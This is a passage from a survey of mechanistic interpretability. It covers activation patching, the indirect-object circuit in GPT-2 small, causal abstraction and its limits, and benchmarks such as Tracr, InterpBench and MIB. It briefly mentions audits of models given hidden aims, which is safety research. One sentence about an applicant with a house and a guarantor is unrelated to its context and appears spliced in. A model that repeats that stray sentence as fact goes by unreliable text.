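Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compared their work at OpenAI to early cell biology, which began when people looked at living things through microscopes. They made three claims about neural networks and called all three speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and it is often just a single neuron.
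2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a part of the network made up of some features and the weights between them.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

The researchers had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim, from a few image classifiers. They had more evidence for the other claims, mostly from a classifier called InceptionV1, in which some neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers altered an image to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, curves appeared. When they rotated a photograph that excited it, it gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle took over. As expected of a curve detector, the neuron had positive weights at each point along its curve from earlier neurons that detect curves at a similar angle, and negative weights from those that detect the opposite angle. The researchers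 also set weights by hand to follow this pattern and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

Some neurons in the same network respond to several different things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to separate these meanings.

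*Zoom In* does not define interpretability. It quotes the researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." Olah and colleagues noted that some people wanted to judge methods by benchmarks and others by user studies. They proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, and making falsifiable claims about it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. They asked whether an explanation is true of the network, where Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked whether it helps people, and they accepted that they could answer only for small parts of the network.

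### Between transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton's taxonomy has no obvious place for this work. Like post-hoc explanation, the work starts from an already trained network, and it uses some of the same tools. One of Lipton's examples of post-hoc visualization was altering an image until it excites a chosen neuron. But the aim is transparency, since the researchers want to know how the model computes its output.

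They come nearest to decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. Curve detectors meet this standard, but InceptionV1 as a whole fails it because it also contains polysemantic neurons. Simulatability is much further off, because a person may be able to follow a short description of a circuit without stepping through the network. Algorithmic transparency is a separate matter, since knowing what a circuit does gives no guarantee about where training will lead.

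The description is also separate from the model, like a LIME explanation, and it may be wrong. Rudin's objection therefore applies unless researchers can test the description against the network.

### Activation patching

The main test is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input and records the activation of some component, then runs it on another input with the recorded activation in place of the component's own. The rest of the network runs as usual. If the output changes, the component was carrying information that mattered to the output. Unlike a photograph with parts greyed out, a patched activation is something the network produced itself, though it may fit badly with the rest of the second run.

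In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a version of this method to study how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is the indirect object, "Mary".

A language model gives every candidate next word a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right one's. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports an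 accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, so the measured accuracy depends on how the task is set up and scored.

Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with one that had three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated, so nothing indicates which name should come next. In a method they called path patching, they replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it sent for the partner sentence, leaving its effects through other heads unchanged. Three heads in the last few layers mattered most. They then looked for the heads that influenced those three, working backwards through the network.

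### The indirect-object circuit

"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies 26 attention heads in seven classes, which together carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Among them are induction heads, which elsewhere help a model continue a repeated pattern by finding what followed the previous occurrence of a word.
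- At the end of the sentence, four heads pick up this signal and turn the next group away from "John". The signal consists mostly of the position of the first "John", and only partly of the name itself.
- Three "name mover" heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers calculated what these heads would write if they attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20%.

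Two other heads make the model less likely to output the correct name. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backups to the circuit. The applicant with both a house and a guarantor posed the same problem for deletion.

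To disable a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The average still encodes that a name is in this position, but not which name. They had tried setting the output to zero but got noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average value.

They then tested the circuit by disabling every head outside it and comparing what was left with the whole model:

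| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone do as well as the model? | Its logit difference is 0.46 lower, so it keeps 87% of the original 3.56 |
| Completeness | Do circuit and model still match after losing the same heads? | Nearly, for random sets and whole classes of heads; an automatic search for bad cases found a gap of 3.09 |
| Minimality | Does each head matter once some others are gone? | Every head accounts for at least 1% of the original difference |

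Faithfulness here means only that the circuit performs like the model, which is less than Jacovi and Goldberg meant by the word. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right name, came within 0.1 of the whole model's performance, closer than the full circuit did. But removing further heads from both the smaller circuit and the model easily showed that this circuit was incomplete. The completeness test is therefore nearer to Jacovi and Goldberg's meaning, and the full circuit failed it in the worst cases.

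The circuit also covers only attention heads. The neurons between the attention layers kept running throughout, and when Wang and colleagues disabled all those beyond the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

Wang and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to predict that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so in 0.4% of cases. They admitted that somebody could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

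### Causal abstraction

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality show whether researchers have found the right heads, but the claim that those heads carry out a particular algorithm needs another kind of test. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed one, based on an existing mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each quantity in the algorithm corresponds to a place in the network, and changing one always has the same effect as changing the other.

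Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum in one place and z in another, and then adds the two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, a researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, takes what it stores in the first place, and patches that into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the first place now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

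A single swap proves little, because other algorithms also predict 12. The table gives the output each hypothesis about the place predicts when the original input is 1, 2, 3.

| What the place stores | Patched from 4, 5, 6 | Patched from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues required the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share of swaps on which the two agree, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

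This is more informative than an attribution score, which would give each place one number for its contribution without showing what it stores. It also improves on probing, in which researchers train a second model to read a quantity from a network's activations. A probe can succeed by reading information the network never uses, whereas a swap changes the output only if the network uses what was swapped.

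Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how the meanings of two complicated sentences are related, using data labelled by a logical procedure. One, based on the language model BERT, was right about 88% of the time, and its internal states partly matched the steps of the procedure. The other, a recurrent network, was right 46% of the time and showed no such match. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the example of adding three numbers, using a version of GPT-2 small trained on that task. It compares each layer with several algorithms, including one for each pair of numbers the network might add first, and treats each algorithm as only a partly faithful description.

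*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents its theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability that "clarifies core concepts". The theory gives an exact meaning to the claim that a certain algorithm explains a certain network, but it doesn't determine which algorithms a person can understand. Every network is a perfect abstraction of itself, since each part matches itself under every swap, but that abstraction explains nothing. Somebody still has to decide whether a step such as adding x and y is simple enough to understand.

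### Can any network match any algorithm?

The stored quantity may not sit in any one neuron. Suppose one neuron holds (x + y) + 3z, another holds (x + y) − z, and the output is their average. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 they hold 12 and 0, and for 4, 5, 6 they hold 27 and 3. Replacing x + y in the first run with its value from the second should give 9 + 3 = 12. Patching only the first neuron gives 13.5 and patching only the second gives 7.5, so neither neuron alone passes the test for storing x + y. But a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second is x + y, and a quarter of their difference is z. If the researcher converts the neurons to these two numbers, replaces x + y, and converts back, the neurons hold 18 and 6, and the output is 12.

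Researchers therefore train a function, called an alignment map, to find the conversion. They usually allow only linear maps, which add up multiples of the activations as in this example. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens without it. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

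- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Some activation of each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

They thought these conditions reasonable for modern networks. Roughly speaking, if a layer still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's next step and set the activations so that the rest of the network gives the matching answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation done by the map.

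Their experiments went beyond the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that could not do the task. They used the indirect-object task and language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm checks whether the first or second person named is the giver, and outputs the other name. With a non-linear map, networks with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps. Adebayo and colleagues had similarly objected that some saliency maps look much the same when a network's weights are random.

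Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other way, while those who allow any map can confirm almost anything. Researchers had already had a similar argument about probes, since a powerful probe may learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Sutter and colleagues say that argument was never settled.

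One could reply that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues concede that it amounts to extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anybody could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. In one of their experiments, a non-linear map matched a small network to an algorithm on only about half the swaps, which they blamed on the map's limited capacity. But this reply doesn't apply to the indirect-object task, where they trained the maps on some examples and measured agreement on others.

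Their results for linear maps offer a better defence. On the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only after full training, and agreement rose roughly in step with the model's skill at the task. Researchers can therefore still learn something by comparing a trained network with a random one under the same simple map. Non-linear maps also needed fewer layers as training went on, which suggests training made the information easier to extract.

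The remaining question is whether linear maps are the right ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this question as part of asking what it means for a system to carry out a computation. It reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that stores a quantity of this kind non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This gives linear maps some support, but researchers who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions. Sutter and colleagues cite several papers as strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. Either way, a claim that an algorithm explains a network is incomplete until it states which maps the researchers allowed, just as a SHAP score means little without its baseline.

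### What does "mechanistic" mean?

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four ways in which researchers use the word:

1. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output.
2. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that looks at a model's activations or weights.
3. In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever a particular community produces. Many of its members came from outside language research and worried that advanced AI could threaten human existence.
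4. In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

The indirect-object circuit is mechanistic in all four senses, but much other work is not. A probe that finds grammatical information in a language model without intervening on it is mechanistic only in the broader senses. Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude most of the field's early work, including the account of induction heads, which doesn't cover how the model recognises a repeated pattern.

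Elhage and colleagues gave an influential early definition in 2021, comparing mechanistic interpretability to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The organisers of ICML's 2024 workshop on the subject described reverse-engineering algorithms into "human-understandable mechanisms". That definition still depends on the word "understandable", whose meaning Doshi-Velez and Kim had left for experiments to explain.

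The cultural senses arose because two groups were studying language models separately. Researchers in natural language processing had used probes, attention maps and analyses of single neurons since about 2016. The newer group published mostly on blogs and forums until 2023, and members of the older group complained that it was rediscovering their methods. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer group, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. As mechanistic interpretability attracted funding and students, many researchers in the older group adopted the name too. The field also returned to using gradient-based attribution, which Olah had wanted to leave behind.

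Newer definitions are attempts to restore a technical meaning. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which has four conditions. A mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself and not the larger system around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace a continuous causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could fail. A LIME explanation fails the second condition because its weights belong to a separate model. The indirect-object circuit does well on all four, except that its causal chain has gaps, such as the neurons between the attention layers. None of the conditions requires a person to understand the explanation.

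In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Under this rule, a probe becomes mechanistic once researchers use what it finds to change the model's behaviour. But the formal definition later in the survey requires only an examination of internal computations, not intervention. The survey thus uses both a narrow and a broad sense of the term, although one of its aims is to make the terminology more precise.

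### Was the confusion resolved or renamed?

There is a good case that causal tests resolved the dispute. Researchers who argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction had no agreed way to settle the question. But researchers can test the claim that an attention head copies names by patching the head, disabling it or giving it new names, and these tests can show that the claim is false. Lipton had asked people who claim transparency to show it directly. Wang and colleagues did so using stated criteria, and reported the one their circuit did not fully meet.

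The opposite view is that the field replaced one vague word with several. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in a layer, while Barez and colleagues define it as any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and affects the behaviour associated with it. Olah and colleagues built circuits out of features, and Wang and colleagues built theirs out of attention heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace a similar vagueness back to "interpretability" itself, but they think "mechanistic" is a special case because it also marks membership of a group. Researchers usually settle disputes over words by arguing in the same venues, but for a long time researchers inside and outside that group did not share any.

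A causal test can succeed even when the field's terms are loosely defined, because it applies to a particular claim and not to the whole field. But Barez and colleagues point out that changing a model's behaviour by intervening on it is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind the behaviour. Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it either, as the backup heads showed on a small scale. Barez and colleagues regard the step from explanation to reliable control as an open challenge, and refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations.

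The tests also don't check whether the explanation helps people understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim would have wanted to know whether people who had studied the indirect-object circuit could predict the model's answers better than people who had not. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they used the circuit to write sentences to mislead the model, but they were the only participants, and nobody tried the task without the circuit.

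## Do models with a known mechanism provide a right answer?

Wang and colleagues could compare their indirect-object circuit with GPT-2 small's behaviour, but not with the circuit the model really uses, because nobody knows that circuit independently. Other researchers have therefore built networks whose computation they know in advance, to test whether interpretability methods recover it. Yang and Kim had a similar aim with their image benchmark, but they fixed only which objects mattered to a network, not how the network computed its answer.

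### Compiling a program into a network

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compared interpretability research to designing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape. Their tool turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. Programmers write in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change each position in a text separately, as a layer of neurons does. Others select positions and average a quantity over them, as an attention head does.

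One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Its first line defines a variable, is_x, that equals 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages is_x over the selected positions. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, in which the tokens lead to is_x, and is_x and the positions lead to the fraction.
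2. It works out which values each variable can take. For texts of up to four tokens, is_x can be 0 or 1, and the fraction can be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. The test for "x" becomes a layer of neurons that works as a lookup table, and the averaging becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers. The test for "x" has to come before the averaging, and a transformer's layers alternate, starting with attention. The network therefore has four layers, of which the first and last do nothing.
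5. It gives each variable its own place in the list of numbers that every position carries from layer to layer. Here the list has 14 numbers: 12 describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

Given the text "x a c x", the neurons write 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the attention head then writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A method meant to find circuits should pick out those neurons, that head and the connection between them.

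Tracr is a compiler, so it has no fixed set of test cases. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the paper that introduced RASP, including sorting and checking brackets, though they had to modify a few. They did not score any discovery methods themselves. Other researchers soon used compiled networks to test ACDC, a method that patches connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference to the output.

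Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable is stored separately, whereas a trained network often stores several features in the same neurons. RASP also cannot express a circuit that makes some next words more likely and others less likely, as the indirect-object circuit does.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that shortens the list of numbers. The network that counts "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. A compressed network that sorts numbers also remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs differed from the original's, with an average similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The original had marked each item's destination by switching on one of several units, while the compressed version seemed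 to store the destination as a single number. The programmers could therefore no longer be sure that their program described the compressed network, which made it a less certain test.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* by training ordinary-looking networks to carry out chosen circuits, aiming for both realism and certainty about the mechanism. *InterpBench* contains 86 small transformers. Eighty-five follow programs compiled by Tracr; GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection. The last transformer follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit, with one head to detect the repeated name, one to suppress it and one to copy the other name.

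The training relies on the swaps used in causal abstraction. Gupta and colleagues assign each part of the program to a part of the new network. They then run both on two inputs, swap a value from the second run into the first, and penalise the new network if its output differs from the program's. An earlier method used only this penalty, which can leave nodes outside the circuit affecting the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. One node computes this correctly, two nodes outside the circuit compute x and −x, and the network adds up all three. Swaps at the first node always give the right answer because the other two cancel, but a swap at either of the other two alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalise any change in the output when they swap a value at a node outside the circuit.

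Gupta and colleagues trained every network in their main set of 16 until it passed both kinds of swap on all the validation data. With the older method, some nodes outside the circuit still had large effects. The stricter method removed these effects, which also did not appear when they replaced a node's activation with its average. Setting activations to zero did reveal effects outside the circuit, and Gupta and colleagues admitted that the circuits might not be "entirely true", though they noted that researchers widely consider this test unreliable.

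To score a discovery method, they used the AUC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above one outside it. They compared five methods:

- ACDC tests each connection by patching.
- Two versions of subnetwork probing learn which parts of the network they can switch off. One works on whole components and the other on connections.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each connection from a gradient. If an activation is 5 and would be 2 on the other input, and the gradient is 0.4, it estimates that patching would lower the output by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This needs only a few runs of the network, whereas real patching needs one for every connection.
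- A variant of edge attribution patching uses integrated gradients, with the other input as the baseline.

ACDC and the variant with integrated gradients did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, on a few tasks that included compiled networks and circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

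Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. The small gradients could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, in which case part of the ranking reflects how the test networks were made.

### Benchmarking ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses ordinary trained models: GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A fifth model, trained in the same way as InterpBench's, has a known indirect-object circuit. Besides indirect-object identification, the tasks are two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions.

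The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method must find the connections that matter for a task. In the causal-variable track, it must find where a model stores a particular quantity. Researchers submit results to a public leaderboard, and the organisers score them on private examples.

Since nobody knows the true circuits of the four ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. They patch everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting input, and record how strongly the circuit prefers the right answer to the contrasting input's answer. Faithfulness is

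f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the difference between the two answers' logits and the empty circuit has everything patched. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

They compute f for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections and plot the results as a curve. One score is the area under the curve, which is high when the circuits do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is low when the circuits behave like the model. The two differ because f can exceed 1. In the indirect-object task, a circuit that leaves out the heads working against the right name may prefer that name more strongly than the model does. This raises the first score but makes the circuit a worse description of the model, so the second score is more relevant for understanding the model.

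Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average on both scores. Methods that choose whole components did badly, perhaps because including a component means including all its connections. Circuits found by patching from a contrasting input also beat those found by substituting average activations, but this is unsurprising because the benchmark scores every circuit by patching from a contrasting input.

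The scores also give very little weight to small circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the range used to calculate the areas, although they are the only ones a person could hope to read.

### Finding a variable that may not exist

In the causal-variable track, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its variables inside a model. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in tests of causal abstraction. For example, one algorithm for adding 17 and 25 computes whether to carry a one. Replacing that variable with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, changes the algorithm's output from 42 to 32. The model's output should change in the same way after the corresponding patch.

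Distributed alignment search, which learns a linear alignment map by training it to make the swaps succeed, did best of the original methods. Mueller and colleagues did not find this surprising, since it is the only one that uses the algorithm to construct its features. Sparse autoencoders, which construct theirs without using the algorithm, did no better than the model's raw activations. This is disappointing for a method meant to separate a model's concepts, although the benchmark tests only concepts that the researchers chose.

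*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. The table shows some scores for Llama-3.1, in per cent, averaged over the model's layers. The first three columns come from a task in which a method must change, say, the continent that the model associates with Paris, but not the language. "Answer position" is the position of the correct option among four.

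| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| Selected raw activations | 68 | 53 | 58 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder units | 64 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| Competition entry, simple non-linear function | 84 | 70 | 72 | not reported | 53 |
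| Competition entry, extra layer of neurons | 83 | 70 | 72 | 81 | not reported |

The two new methods did much better on the facts about cities. But Arad and colleagues warned that non-linear methods may appear to find variables that the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues had shown, and called for more controls. A method can get the same score whether it finds a variable in the model or constructs one.

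A low score is just as ambiguous. Every method did badly on the carry, and Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models may have no such variable or may store it non-linearly. They found apparent successes in Llama when they swapped between sums chosen to differ only in the carry, but these disappeared when they chose the sums at random. In the chosen sums, the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer, which is probably what the method had found. A model with a known algorithm would resolve the ambiguity, because the researchers would know whether it had a carry variable.

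Three teams entered eight methods in the competition's circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and its circuits did the tasks best. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of data to the next, and its circuits matched the models' behaviour especially well. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that which method was best depended on the score used. They reported no results for these entries on the model with a known circuit.

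### How many right answers are there?

Scoring a method against a known circuit assumes that a network has one correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

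The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave the right answers with the rest removed. They found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates. A neuron might output 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1.1 when both are. If everything above 0.2 counts as "on", the neuron computes OR, and if only values above 0.8 count, it computes AND. Either reading is acceptable if the rest of the circuit can be read consistently with it. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 each.

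They also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for places that matched its steps under every swap. They listed 56 formulas for XOR but tried only two on this network. Both matched perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

Some of these numbers make the problem look worse than it is. The 85 circuits only had to give the right outputs, a much weaker requirement than the completeness and minimality tests that Wang and colleagues applied. Two circuits also count as different if one just has an extra connection. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because perfect agreement under swaps is the standard for causal abstraction, and two different algorithms met it in the same network.

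The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

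Méloux and colleagues accepted that these networks are very different from large language models, but argued that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also considered whether the problem matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works. But someone who wants to know whether the network computes a certain intermediate step has no answer if one perfect explanation includes that step and another leaves it out.

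They suggested that stricter criteria might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Gupta and colleagues' second penalty enforces something like this during training, so InterpBench shows fairly clearly which attention heads belong to the circuit. What those heads compute is less clear, because two algorithms might pass the same swaps. Tracr provides the most secure answer because its compiler derives the weights directly from the program, but its networks are the least realistic.

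### Does success carry over to trained models?

Lindner and colleagues said that researchers should treat tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar", not a full validation. Gupta and colleagues similarly called their collection a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. On both views, a method can pass these tests and still fail on real models. Gupta and colleagues' view also implies that researchers can discard a method that fails the tests, but Lindner and colleagues allowed that some methods might fail because they rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack.

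Mueller and colleagues scored the same methods on a model with a known indirect-object circuit and on ordinary models doing the same task, and their results support that caution. In the first column of the table, higher is better. The other columns give the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
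| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching on components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Patching every connection did worse than random scores on the known circuit but better than any other method on GPT-2 small. Anyone who had required a method to pass on the known circuit first would have rejected this one. The version with average activations ranked second on the known circuit, but on GPT-2 small it was about ten times as far from the model's behaviour as the leading methods.

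Some of the results do agree. Integrated gradients over activations did best on the known circuit and was at or near the top on both ordinary models, while attribution patching on components did badly everywhere. Exact patching's success was also limited to GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues thought this might be because they could run it on only a small number of examples, or because it tests each connection separately when several matter together.

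This is only one known circuit, and the columns measure different things. A method could find the right connections and still score badly on behaviour if it misjudged their order of importance. But the comparison is probably about as direct as possible, because calculating an AUC for GPT-2 small would require knowing its true circuit.

Gupta and colleagues offer indirect evidence that InterpBench's networks resemble ordinarily trained ones. For 11 randomly chosen tasks, they also trained a network in the ordinary way, ran ACDC on all the versions, and measured accuracy after replacing the components ACDC rejected with averages. The ordinary networks' results correlated better with those of InterpBench's networks than with those of the compiled ones. The weights of InterpBench's networks were also distributed much more like an ordinary network's. This supports using InterpBench instead of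 bare compiled networks, but all these networks are tiny and each does a single task, whereas a language model does many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues also left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because their networks had too few features to test them properly.

### Which tests did the workshops ask for?

Lindner and colleagues cite Lipton when they observe that researchers do not agree on how to evaluate interpretability, and these benchmarks partly provide what he wanted. A researcher who claims to have found a circuit can now state what that means and have someone else check it on unseen examples. Mueller and colleagues openly describe a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important.

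In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, all of this is functionally-grounded evaluation, since no people take part. They recommended validating such measures in experiments on people, but none of these researchers did so for AUC or faithfulness. Neither measure was designed to show whether people understand the result. For example, a circuit containing half of an 8-billion-parameter model's connections can have a perfect faithfulness score.

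The benchmarks can show that a proposed circuit is wrong by comparing it with a model's known mechanism. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of proxies, such as the number of features in a model, cannot test correctness in this way. Counting the rules in a list, for instance, shows how sparse it is but not whether it correctly describes anything else. The benchmarks therefore meet Jacovi and Goldberg's call for graded measures of faithfulness better than they meet the workshops' demand for evidence that explanations help people. Audits in which one team gives a model a hidden aim and another team looks for it come closer to providing that evidence.

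Networks with known mechanisms would also make experiments on people easier to run. An experimenter could show participants the circuit that a method recovered from the "x"-counting network and ask what the network outputs for "a x x". The right answer is 0, 1/2 and 2/3, and someone who understood the circuit could work it out without running the network. Neither InterpBench nor the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes such a test.

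## Should interpretability use human concepts or find the model's own?

An ordinary trained network learns its own variables, so they don't come with names, unlike the variables someone chooses when compiling a network to count the letter "x". Researchers can describe a trained network by starting from concepts people already have, such as stripes or gender, and measuring how much the output depends on them. Or they can try to recover the units the network computes with, whether or not anyone has a word for them. Been Kim, who organised the early workshops, has worked on both approaches.

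### Regions and words that people already use

Two papers in the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* used people as the standard. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) studied networks that answer questions about photographs and give each region an attention weight. They wanted to know whether the heavily weighted regions were the ones people would choose to look at. They showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to rub the mouse over the parts that helped answer the question, which sharpened those parts. In a trial, other people who saw only the partly sharpened photographs answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for the original photographs, so the workers had evidently sharpened most of what was needed.

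Das and colleagues ranked the regions in each map and measured how well the rankings agreed with those from the workers' maps:

| Map compared with a worker's map | Rank correlation | After removing workers' maps that favour the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Best network's attention | 0.26 | 0.11 |
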